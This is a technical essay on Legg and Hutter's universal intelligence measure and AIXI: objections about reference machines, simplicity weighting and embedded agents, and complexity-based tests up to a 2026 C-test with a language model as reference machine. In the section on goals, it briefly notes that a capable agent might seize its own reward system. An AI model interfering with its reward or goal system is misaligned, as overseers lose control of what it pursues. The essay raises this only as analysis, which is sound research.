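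Universal intelligence also differs in measuring how quickly an agent learns as well as what it can eventually do. A machine can win a five-minute imitation game almost entirely with what it already knows. Under the universal measure, the agent isn't told which environment it is in, and the rewards it earns while finding out count towards its score. In the environment that rewards alternating between up and down, the reward halves each turn, so an agent that repeated the same action for its first ten turns would lose more than 99% of the reward available.

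Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. They argued that solving a difficult problem immediately may only show experience, while solving it in the very long run may only require trying a vast number of possible solutions. However, an agent could score well in many simple environments because its designers had built in suitable responses, and Legg and Hutter's formula would not distinguish this from learning.

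Because the measure is purely behavioural, Block's lookup table would get a very high score if it covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter are willing to call such a table intelligent because it could solve a huge range of problems. They similarly reply to Searle that understanding is relevant only if it affects performance somewhere, in which case the score already reflects it.

Legg and Hutter also ignore how much computing power an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They seem right about the rat, but ignoring computing power makes universal intelligence a poor guide to which of two programs is better designed. They treat how much intelligence a program achieves for the computation it uses as a separate question.

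### A scale from human-level AI to AIXI

Nobody can calculate a system's exact universal intelligence, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one outputs the string is not a reliable way to find it, because some programs run forever and there is no general method for telling which.

Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a practical test, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. They can't check for every possible regularity, so in practice they apply statistical tests. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have constructed a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence based on a fixed set of tasks would have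 the same weakness.

Today the definition is used mainly to think about progress in AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use it to put human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, perhaps in a tenth of the time. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which increasingly powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

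Genewein and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's measure hypothetical, say they don't use it literally, and don't calculate any scores. Because the scale is continuous, they can leave the boundaries of AGI and ASI vague and assume only that ASI scores significantly higher than AGI. They describe progress in AI as a rise in this score, or in average performance on some other very broad set of tasks. They note that two systems with similar scores could be good at very different things.

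The report uses universal intelligence to explain what the scale measures, and human performance to mark the two points below AIXI. This brings back the human standard that the definition was supposed to avoid. Genewein and colleagues recognise that this standard changes as better tools and education make people more capable. They limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, partly so that the experts can't build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

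An ASI would plausibly have a higher universal intelligence than an AGI, but it is much less clear that the difference would be large. Running a company or developing a drug presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so success at such tasks would add almost nothing to the literal score. An ASI's advantage would have to come from environments with short descriptions, some of which may still be very hard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they also mention a softer version that only makes such tasks more probable.

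AIXI is a method of learning that starts from nothing, whereas a trained language model has already done most of its learning. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should therefore be compared with the model's architecture and training algorithm, judged by average performance over a whole lifetime of learning. Any comparison with the trained model itself should assume that AIXI has seen the same training data. The model might still do better on a particular benchmark, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tasks grew.

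In practice, researchers can test a system on only a limited number of tasks. Genewein and colleagues think that no one has yet solved the problem of designing a finite test that measures general superhuman intelligence rather than superhuman performance on a collection of separate tasks.

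## Objections to the Legg-Hutter definition

### The reference machine

Switching to another reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is harmless for some purposes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the example of Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences using the same kind of weights. Changing the machine there adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence is. But in universal intelligence, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a constant difference in length can change which of two agents scores higher.

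In the toy comparison of a specialist and a generalist, the three environments had complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the generalist scored more than five times as much as the specialist. Now suppose someone builds a second machine, using a trick from *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008). On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the 10-bit environment, in which the specialist is perfect. If a program starts with nine 0s, the machine removes them and runs the rest as the old machine would. All other programs do nothing. The new machine is still universal, since it can run everything the old one could, but the complexities are now 12, 14 and 1 bits.

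| Complexity on the new machine | Weight | Added to specialist's score | Added to generalist's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |
| 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each complexity has changed by only nine bits, and neither agent behaves any differently, but the specialist now wins easily.

Hibbard proved that for any environment, there is a machine on which every agent's score is arbitrarily close to half its reward in that environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue scores almost 0.5, which is about as high as any agent can score on that machine. Deep Blue's sensibly low score earlier therefore depends on using a machine on which chess takes a long program.

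Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would change the scores of highly intelligent agents very little. They also said that their ranking of simple agents, from the random one upwards, was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. This is a reasonable reply to Hibbard's example, because nobody would naturally choose a machine with a special one-bit command for chess.

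### What Leike and Hutter proved

Leike and Hutter's results are harder to dismiss. They used a version of the measure that discounts future rewards and covers a slightly wider set of environments, and asked how badly AIXI could behave with an unfavourable reference machine.

Their main construction starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always do nothing". They pair it with an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. There is a reference machine that gives this environment so much weight that AIXI starts out 99% sure of being in it. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so AIXI will follow the rule if it expects more than that from doing so.

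AIXI also never discovers that the threat is empty. While it obeys, the ordinary world and the threatening one produce the same observations, so its 99% confidence in the threat never changes. A bad machine therefore does more harm to an agent than to a predictor, because a predictor finds out about each of its mistakes, while an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

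Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward still learns to predict well, because threats of future punishment don't affect its choices.

For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which all agents get the same score. Every program on this machine begins with one bit for each turn of the agent's life. If the bit is 1, the environment treats the agent's action on that turn as the opposite action. All patterns of 0s and 1s have equal weight, so every action has the same expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a construction that stops AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, from taking any actions.

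For any reference machine used to measure intelligence, there is another machine whose AIXI gets a Legg-Hutter score close to the minimum. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores as close as one likes to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter also weaken two other arguments for AIXI. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that this is true of every agent. If a rival behaves differently from a given agent at some point, there is a computable environment that rewards the given agent from then on and punishes the rival. The second argument relies on proofs that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in many standard classes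 of problem. Those proofs don't carry over to the class of all computable environments, which is the class used to define universal intelligence.

One remedy would be to find a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined machines simulating one another at random, with easier simulations more likely. He wanted to use the long-run share of time spent on each machine as an objective measure of how natural that machine was, but these shares never settle to fixed values.

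It would not help much to require instead a short translation program between the chosen machine and one that everybody trusts, because people would still have to agree on which machine to trust. The translation programs between bad machines and good ones can also be surprisingly short. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, running an ordinary program on the machine with the 99% threat takes only about seven extra bits. Translating in the other direction also takes only a short program if the rule of behaviour is as simple as "do nothing".

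Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter cite the agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. It achieves this partly by taking exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where its rewards are terrible but no action could improve them. Extra exploration changes the agent but leaves any flaw in the measure in place.

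Leike and Hutter's theorems show that a bad choice of reference machine can badly distort the measure, but they do not show that a sensible choice would. With an ordinary programming language as the reference machine, a chess engine would probably still score very low. However, someone has to choose the language, and another reasonable choice might rank two similar agents differently. Universal intelligence therefore depends more on human conventions than its name suggests.

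### Whether simple environments should count more

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, they might not agree that simple environments should count more. The obvious alternative is to count all environments equally. Legg and Hutter rejected this because there are infinitely many environments, but one could consider only a large finite set of them.

Hibbard showed that equal weights can make the measure useless. He considered environments with a fixed number of possible states, none of which ever occurs twice. If all these environments have the same weight, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is because for each environment in which an action earns a high reward at some point, there is another that is identical except that the action earns a low reward at that point. For example, "yes" might have paid in the first twelve rounds of Legg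 and Hutter's game with the $10 notes. A thirteenth "yes" would still lose in as many environments as it wins, so an agent gains nothing by noticing the pattern.

Hibbard's result is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all optimisation methods do equally well on average across all finite problems. Some critics had used that theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, and Hibbard's result supports them to some extent. A useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps predict the future, but this doesn't imply that an environment's weight should halve with each extra bit in its shortest description.

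Hibbard also doubts that Occam's razor belongs in the measure. Shorter programs are better when a scientist is looking for one that explains some data, but the programs in Legg and Hutter's measure are environments that test the agent. Longer programs tend to be harder tests, which arguably should count more. Because the measure gives shorter programs more weight, a lucky first move in a very simple environment can add more to an agent's score than good play in a very difficult one.

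There are two good reasons to give very complex environments little weight. If the total weight is finite and the number of environments is infinite, the weights must eventually approach zero, so very complex environments must count for little under any scheme. It may also make sense to weight environments by how likely they are to occur, and random bits are more likely to produce a short program than a long one. Hibbard's own proposal limits the environments to programs between a minimum and a maximum length, so the weights need not approach zero and the more complex environments could have more weight. He would write the programs in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and actions, because people predict much of the physical world by noticing that one quantity is close to another.

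*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that there is no serious foundation for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple things combine into complex ones throughout nature, as particles form molecules and people form firms. Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, which are easier to compute and often predict new data better, but those reasons don't require the truth to be simple. The paper also argues that "simplicity" is vague and that scientists needn't choose a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

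The last two objections do little to weaken Legg and Hutter's definition. Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure of simplicity once the machine is fixed, and AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits the data instead of choosing one. The objection that nobody has shown the world to be simple is more serious. In decision theory, we can at least reject an option if another does as well in every possible situation and better in some. Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality means that this test rejects no agent when every computable environment is possible. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on the weights given to environments, and Legg and Hutter justify theirs only by Occam's razor.

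### A world full of other agents

People use much of their intelligence to deal with other people, but situations that involve other people usually have long descriptions, so the Legg-Hutter definition gives them little weight. For example, a program for poker against an opponent who bets at random needs little more than the rules. If the opponent is skilled, the program must also generate skilled play. If this takes another 1,000 bits, the game gets only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the game against the random opponent. An agent that beats random players and loses to everyone else would then get almost the same credit for poker as a champion.

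Other agents also learn, so the environment keeps changing, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. An agent that only repeats what has worked will do badly against opponents who have adapted to it. Instead, it has to predict what they will do next while they are trying to predict what it will do.

A defender of Occam's razor can reply that weights based on simplicity do not rule out a social world, because a short program may produce complicated inhabitants. The laws of physics, for example, may be fairly short, yet they have produced people. Meulemans and colleagues add that a world whose agents resemble one another has a shorter description than one whose agents are all different, because much of one agent's description can be reused for the others.

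The reply shows that social environments can have more weight than one would expect, but probably not enough to matter. A program for a social environment must also specify which inhabitant the agent controls and what counts as a reward. If environments of up to about 100 bits determine almost the whole score, their programs have little room to specify other agents. Testers who want to measure social ability could add other agents to the environments, but the score would then depend on which agents they chose, much as the result of an imitation game depends on the interrogators.

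### Goals that are not rewards

The formula assumes that an agent receives its goals as rewards from the environment. This is natural for a program trained to collect points, but less so for a system trained mainly to predict text. People may also have goals that they will never receive a signal for achieving, such as their children being happy after they die.

Legg and Hutter describe a separate goal system that has to be outside the agent's control, since a perfect agent would otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. This separation is enough for a laboratory test, where testers can protect the goal system, but it is less convincing for a very capable agent in the real world, which might be able to interfere with it.

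Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose a version of AIXI that can use almost any rule for assigning a value to a whole history of actions and observations, instead of adding up rewards. They prove that a best policy exists if the rule is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future matter very little.

One complication is how to value histories that stop. Suppose an agent can safely take a reward of 1 on each turn or try for 2, with a 50% chance each time that the history ends before it receives the reward. If the first turn has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, always playing safe has an expected value of 1 and always taking the risk has an expected value of 2/3. This calculation assumes that nothing after the end has any value. A more general goal requires a choice about how to value an interrupted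 history, and an agent whose only goal is to finish one job might lose nothing by stopping afterwards.

Wyeth and Hutter's proposal changes which goals an ideal agent can have, but it doesn't immediately provide a better measure. If two agents have different goals, their results are on different scales. If both are given the same goals, testers still have to decide how much weight to give each goal as well as each environment.

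### Time and energy

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before each move can get the same score as one that answers in a second. Several older definitions exclude such an agent. The computer scientist Pei Wang, for example, defined intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

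Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not mention limited resources. They think mentioning the limits is unnecessary if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and wrong if they are avoidable, because a new kind of computer with vastly more power would be no less intelligent for having it. The second point seems right. The first is weaker, because their formula ignores the limits and gives its top score to an agent with unlimited computing power.

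Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, measures efficiency separately instead of adding it to the definition of intelligence. He replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of weighted tasks. A system's intelligence is its weighted performance on the list, and its watts-per-intelligence is the power it uses divided by that number. A system that scores 0.5 and uses 20 watts has a watts-per-intelligence of 40, while one that scores 0.7 and uses 700 watts has a watts-per-intelligence of 1,000.

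The ratio depends on the hardware as well as the program. Perrier argues that the same image classifier would have a worse ratio on an ordinary processor than on a graphics chip, and a better one on hardware that, like neurons, computes only when something changes. He also derives a minimum for the ratio from Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The derivation depends on his assumption that a system's intelligence score can rise no faster than the number of irreversible operations it performs, such as erasing bits. He acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this holds.

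A ratio can also make very weak systems look good. A device that scored 0.01 and used a thousandth of a watt would need only 0.1 watts per unit, far less than either of the systems above, though it could do almost nothing. Reporting intelligence and power as two separate numbers is better.

### The agent outside its world

Real agents are part of the world they act in. A robot can drop its own computer or run down its own battery, and other agents can study its code. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards, and the environment can't alter the agent's rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. AIXI can't consider the hypothesis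 that the world contains AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and the hypotheses it considers are all computable.

The framework leaves out damage to the agent itself, but it can represent some cases. If an agent controlling a robot smashes the robot's computer, the environment can give zero reward from then on, whatever the agent does. An agent can therefore learn from hints that some actions are fatal. This doesn't cover less drastic damage, such as an accident that leaves the agent running but makes it reason badly.

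An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. They called the modified agent "joint AIXI" and considered an environment in which the reward always equals the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. A person would notice this within a few turns, and ordinary AIXI would learn it too. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident about the next reward.

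This failure may be less serious than it sounds, because no program could produce such a sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it uses for prediction stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever the actions are. Whether this also works when chance is involved is an open problem.

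Meulemans and colleagues propose a more ambitious repair. Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and predict both what they will observe and what they will do. This requires the true universe to be among the hypotheses. The proposal meets this requirement with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. An agent can then consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach because an algorithm can approximate such an oracle increasingly well over time. They warn that the agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

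An agent can act differently if it includes itself in its predictions. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 point each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Under standard game theory, neither should cooperate, because each gets more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But an agent that predicts its own choice, and knows that its copy reasons in the same way, expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

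It is not obvious how to score intelligence under a theory that treats the agent as part of the universe. Legg and Hutter can put two agents in the same environment because their environment doesn't include the agent. If the universe includes the agent, replacing the agent produces a different universe, so a tester would need a rule for deciding when two universes count as the same test.

### What an incomputable definition is good for

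The main obstacle to calculating an agent's universal intelligence is that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. The infinite number of environments matters less, because a finite number of them account for nearly all of the score, as Hibbard notes.

To see why no program can calculate the complexity of every string, suppose one existed and was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than two million bits. But that string's complexity can't be more than two million bits, because a program of little more than a million bits prints it, so the supposed program can't exist.

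Researchers can still find an upper limit on an environment's complexity, because the complexity is at most the length of any program that produces the environment. But they generally can't rule out a shorter program, which may change a ranking. If somebody found a 2-bit program for the toy specialist's best environment, the specialist would score 0.27 and the generalist 0.24.

Despite these objections, the definition is useful because it is exact enough to answer questions that a vague one can't. Legg and Hutter wondered whether there might be a limit below AIXI's score that no computable agent could exceed. Leike and Hutter showed that there isn't, at least for their version of the measure. An agent that stored enough of AIXI's first moves in a table could score as close to AIXI as one liked. Nobody could calculate what to put in the table, but an agent that contained it would be computable.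 Most of the objections to the reference machine are also theorems, which nobody could have proved about the informal definition, "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

A definition can also guide the design of practical tests. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute that takes running time into account. Their comparison with tests for randomness is a good one, except that two tests of universal intelligence based on different reference machines may be approximating different rankings. All tests for randomness have the same target, because whether an infinite sequence is random doesn't depend on the reference machine.

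## Tests built on algorithmic complexity

Anyone who wants to turn universal intelligence into a test has to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something a computer can calculate. The usual substitute comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who counted a program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the definition as follows:

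Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that output x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program length. Suppose a 20-bit program outputs a string in 1,024 steps, and a 25-bit program outputs the same string in 8 steps. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on length, so the 20-bit program has the lower value. Under Levin complexity, the 25-bit program has the lower total, at 25 + 3 = 28 bits compared with 20 + 10 = 30 bits for the shorter program.

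Counting running time makes the measure computable. Suppose a program that lists the string has a total cost of 64 bits. A program of ℓ bits can beat it only if ℓ is less than 64 and the program finishes within 2^(64−ℓ) steps. There are at most 2^ℓ programs of that length, so trying every program of every length takes at most about 10²¹ steps. Programs that run forever no longer prevent the calculation from ending, because the tester can stop each one at its limit. For a long string, however, the calculation would take far too long.

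Levin complexity also measures how hard it is to find the program behind a string. A search can run all programs side by side, giving a program half as much time for each extra bit of length. It takes at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps to find a program of length ℓ that runs for τ steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. Ten more bits of difficulty therefore make the search about a thousand times longer. Hernández-Orallo considers this connection to search time more important than the measure's computability.

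*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restating Legg and Hutter's definition with the "Speed Prior", another weighting that accounts for computing time.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test (C for comprehension) in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*. As in the letter-series questions of an IQ test, the test-taker sees the beginning of a series and has to continue it, but short programs in a minimal programming language generate the letters. The designers find a series' complexity by running programs, shortest first, until one produces it.

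That complexity, a variant of Levin complexity, sets the difficulty of the question. *AI Evaluation* (2014) gives examples with complexities of 9, 12 and 14, and stresses that these values don't depend on how hard people find the series. In an ordinary IQ test, a question is hard if many people get it wrong.

Any series can continue in many ways, so the designers also had to decide which series have a right answer. They kept a series only if no program of similar length continues it differently, and they called this requirement unquestionability.

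The series a, b, c, a passes because all the short programs that fit the four letters continue with b. The obvious rule is to repeat "a, b, c", which gives b next. The rule "the alphabet, but with a in fourth place" gives e, but a program for it is longer because it needs extra instructions for the exception.

The series a, b, b, c, c fails as a test item because two programs of similar length continue it differently, so neither answer is clearly better. The rule "write the nth letter n times" gives c as the next letter, while "write a once and each later letter twice" gives d. Showing a sixth letter would eliminate one of these rules, and the designers could then check whether any other rule of similar length competes with the one that remains.

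This requirement addresses a common complaint about such puzzles, that a clever person can justify any answer. It also means the puzzles take a lot of computation to produce. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs.

A high score on the C-test may not require much intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, note that a fairly simple program had scored well on IQ tests by 2003, and infer that such programs could also do well on the C-test. Legg and Veness point out that the test also leaves out exploration, because nothing a person does while continuing a series changes what they see next.

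### People against a simple learning program

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an interactive test in which agents act and collect rewards. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which improves with more time. The test adjusts the complexity of its environments to suit the agent, so that a weak agent doesn't spend a long time on problems it can't solve.

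In every environment, an agent that acts at random must have an expected reward of zero, which gives all environments the same baseline. There must also be no action that leaves the agent stuck with good or bad rewards whatever it does afterwards. This rules out the threats that Leike and Hutter used to paralyse AIXI, as well as environments that reward every agent.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation and updates it after every step. The people and the program did the same seven exercises, each in a small world of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved between cells in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones. The player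 could see everything but had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next.

The researchers tried not to favour either people or machines. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull to mark Evil, and a clear arrow showed whether each reward was positive or negative. The seven exercises totalled 350 moves, which the researchers expected to take people about 20 minutes.

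On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference is not statistically significant. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from people scoring about 0.05 higher to about 0.09 lower. Although the trial was small, it would probably have detected a large human advantage at this task.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence against the test, because they did not think Q-learning was very intelligent. There is also a good reason to distrust the result without taking humans as the standard. Q-learning's table needs an entry for each situation, so the program fails in a world where it rarely meets the same situation twice. People manage in such worlds every day, but a test with at most nine cells gives them no chance to show it.

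The trial had other features that helped the program. The researchers chose Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. Good and Evil did not react to the player, so social skills were useless, and nothing learned in one exercise was much help in the next. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mostly blame the preference for simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction. They recommend giving more weight to environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and interact with other agents.

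The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed. Rewards tended to be lower when the pattern was harder to compress, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44).

The trial is weaker evidence against universal intelligence itself. Legg and Veness object that the environments did not come from a universal machine, and they suspect that simple random patterns favour algorithms over people. The full anytime test, which adapts its difficulty and limits thinking time, might also have given a different result.

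### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness tried to stay closer to the original definition with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid calculating complexity altogether. If one writes a program by choosing its bits at random, each extra bit halves the probability of getting that particular program. Short programs therefore turn up more often by just the right amount, and the tester needs only to run the agent in many random environments and average its rewards:

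AIQ = (reward in environment 1 + … + reward in environment N) / N

This differs slightly from Legg and Hutter's formula, which uses only the shortest program that produces an environment. Here every such program contributes to the environment's weight, though the shortest contributes the most. One disadvantage is that the tester learns only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity.

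The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols. In each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that some environments involve chance. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, to exclude programs that never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

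They tested six kinds of agent. From lowest to highest, the AIQ scores in the longest trials, of 100,000 turns, put them in this order:

1. an agent that acts at random;
2. an agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores its observations;
3. basic Q-learning;
4. a version of Q-learning that also passes credit back to earlier actions;
5. a similar program that adjusts its own learning rate;
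6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. When the agents had less time to learn, all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex world model took longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. An AIQ score therefore depends on how long the trials last, and no length is obviously right.

Tests of MC-AIXI also checked whether the score rises when a program gets more resources. The score rose steadily as the agent did more planning. Letting the agent form larger models of the world helped only up to a point, perhaps because the trials were too short for it to use them.

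The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, the order of the outputs or the limit on computing time. This is mildly reassuring about the reference machine, but these were small changes to one machine, BF. They acknowledge that BF is a single data point, though it gives them some hope that it was the first machine they tried.

Random environments generated by programs of fewer than five symbols were uninteresting, but by 30 symbols, or roughly 100 bits, Legg and Veness found many of them incomprehensible. A definition in which environments of up to 100 bits determine nearly the whole score can therefore still include some hard problems.

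AIQ is a sensible way to compare learning algorithms, and it ranks them as most researchers would. It would be very awkward to use on people, because at the four seconds per move that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues assumed, 100,000 turns in a single environment would take more than four days of continuous play. Most of the agents were tested on 10,000 sampled environments.

### A language model as the reference machine

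Minimal machines such as BF have no built-in facts about the world. They need a long program to list the months of the year, so any question that mentions months would count as very complex. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version of the C-test, called C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine instead. The programs are phrases in plain English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

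He measures a phrase's length by the probability the language model assigns to its wording. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long, and each halving adds another bit. The running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates before finishing its answer. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

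The difficulty of a series is the length in bits of the shortest hint that lets the reference machine, Qwen3-14B, continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. If the model needs no hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm, which is why the easiest series in the test have a difficulty of about 8 bits.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the rules. Each series then has to pass three checks:

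1. Gemini must produce the same terms whenever it follows the rule.
2. No rival rule may fit the visible terms at a similar cost. The series must beat its rivals by about 20 bits, roughly the cost of the cheapest clause beginning "except". If it doesn't, the test shows more terms.
3. Qwen3-14B must continue the series correctly when it gets a hint or the rule itself. A series that passes this check is certified.

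A small model can help to test much stronger ones by certifying rules, because following a rule is easier than discovering it. Qwen3-14B can confirm that a rule works even if neither it nor any stronger system could have found the rule from the visible terms. The difficulty of a question is also known in advance, whereas ordinary methods estimate it from how many people or models answer correctly.

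One of the series takes its terms in turn from three lists: Michelin stars, the basic tastes and the days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The first 13 terms include only four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the 14th should be the fifth taste, "umami". Without a hint, Qwen3-14B answered "sweet" again. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint adds 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens Qwen3-14B used add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits.

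The models taking the test saw the same 13 terms without the hint and had to give the next five. Only 14 of their 36 attempts were right. The most common mistake was to continue with "sweet", though it is debatable whether this was wrong. The test ruled out a cycle of four tastes because describing the whole series that way takes at least 165 bits, compared with 131.5 for the intended rule. But Qwen3-14B continued with four tastes without any hint, so once the 13 terms are visible, that answer takes fewer bits than the intended one. Repeating the four tastes is therefore arguably the simpler pattern, and the original C-test was meant to exclude such cases.

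### Results of the 2026 test

Gemini generated 151 series, and 51 of them passed all three checks with Qwen3-14B. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two open-model developers attempted each series three times. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got 59% of its attempts entirely right on the 71 series that passed at least the first two checks, and the weakest got about 9%.

Across the 51 certified series, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Models did worse on the series that the theory rated as harder, and this held for each of the twelve models separately. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines:

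| Reference machine | Certified series | Correlation of difficulty with success | Hardest series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion parameters) | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits |

The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order whichever of the three reference machines was used, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. However, all three machines are language models trained on similar text, and two belong to the same family. For each of the two larger machines, its own difficulty values predicted its mistakes better than the other's values did. Hernández-Orallo sensibly kept all three machines out of the twelve models.

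The correlation of −0.79 supports the idea that difficulty depends on description length, but it doesn't yet support Levin's addition of the logarithm of running time. Without the time term, the correlation is −0.78. Even the complexity of the visible terms alone gives −0.68, and with only 51 series, the difference from −0.79 could be chance. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this and expects time to matter more in longer tasks. But the logarithm grows slowly, so a million tokens would add only about 20 bits.

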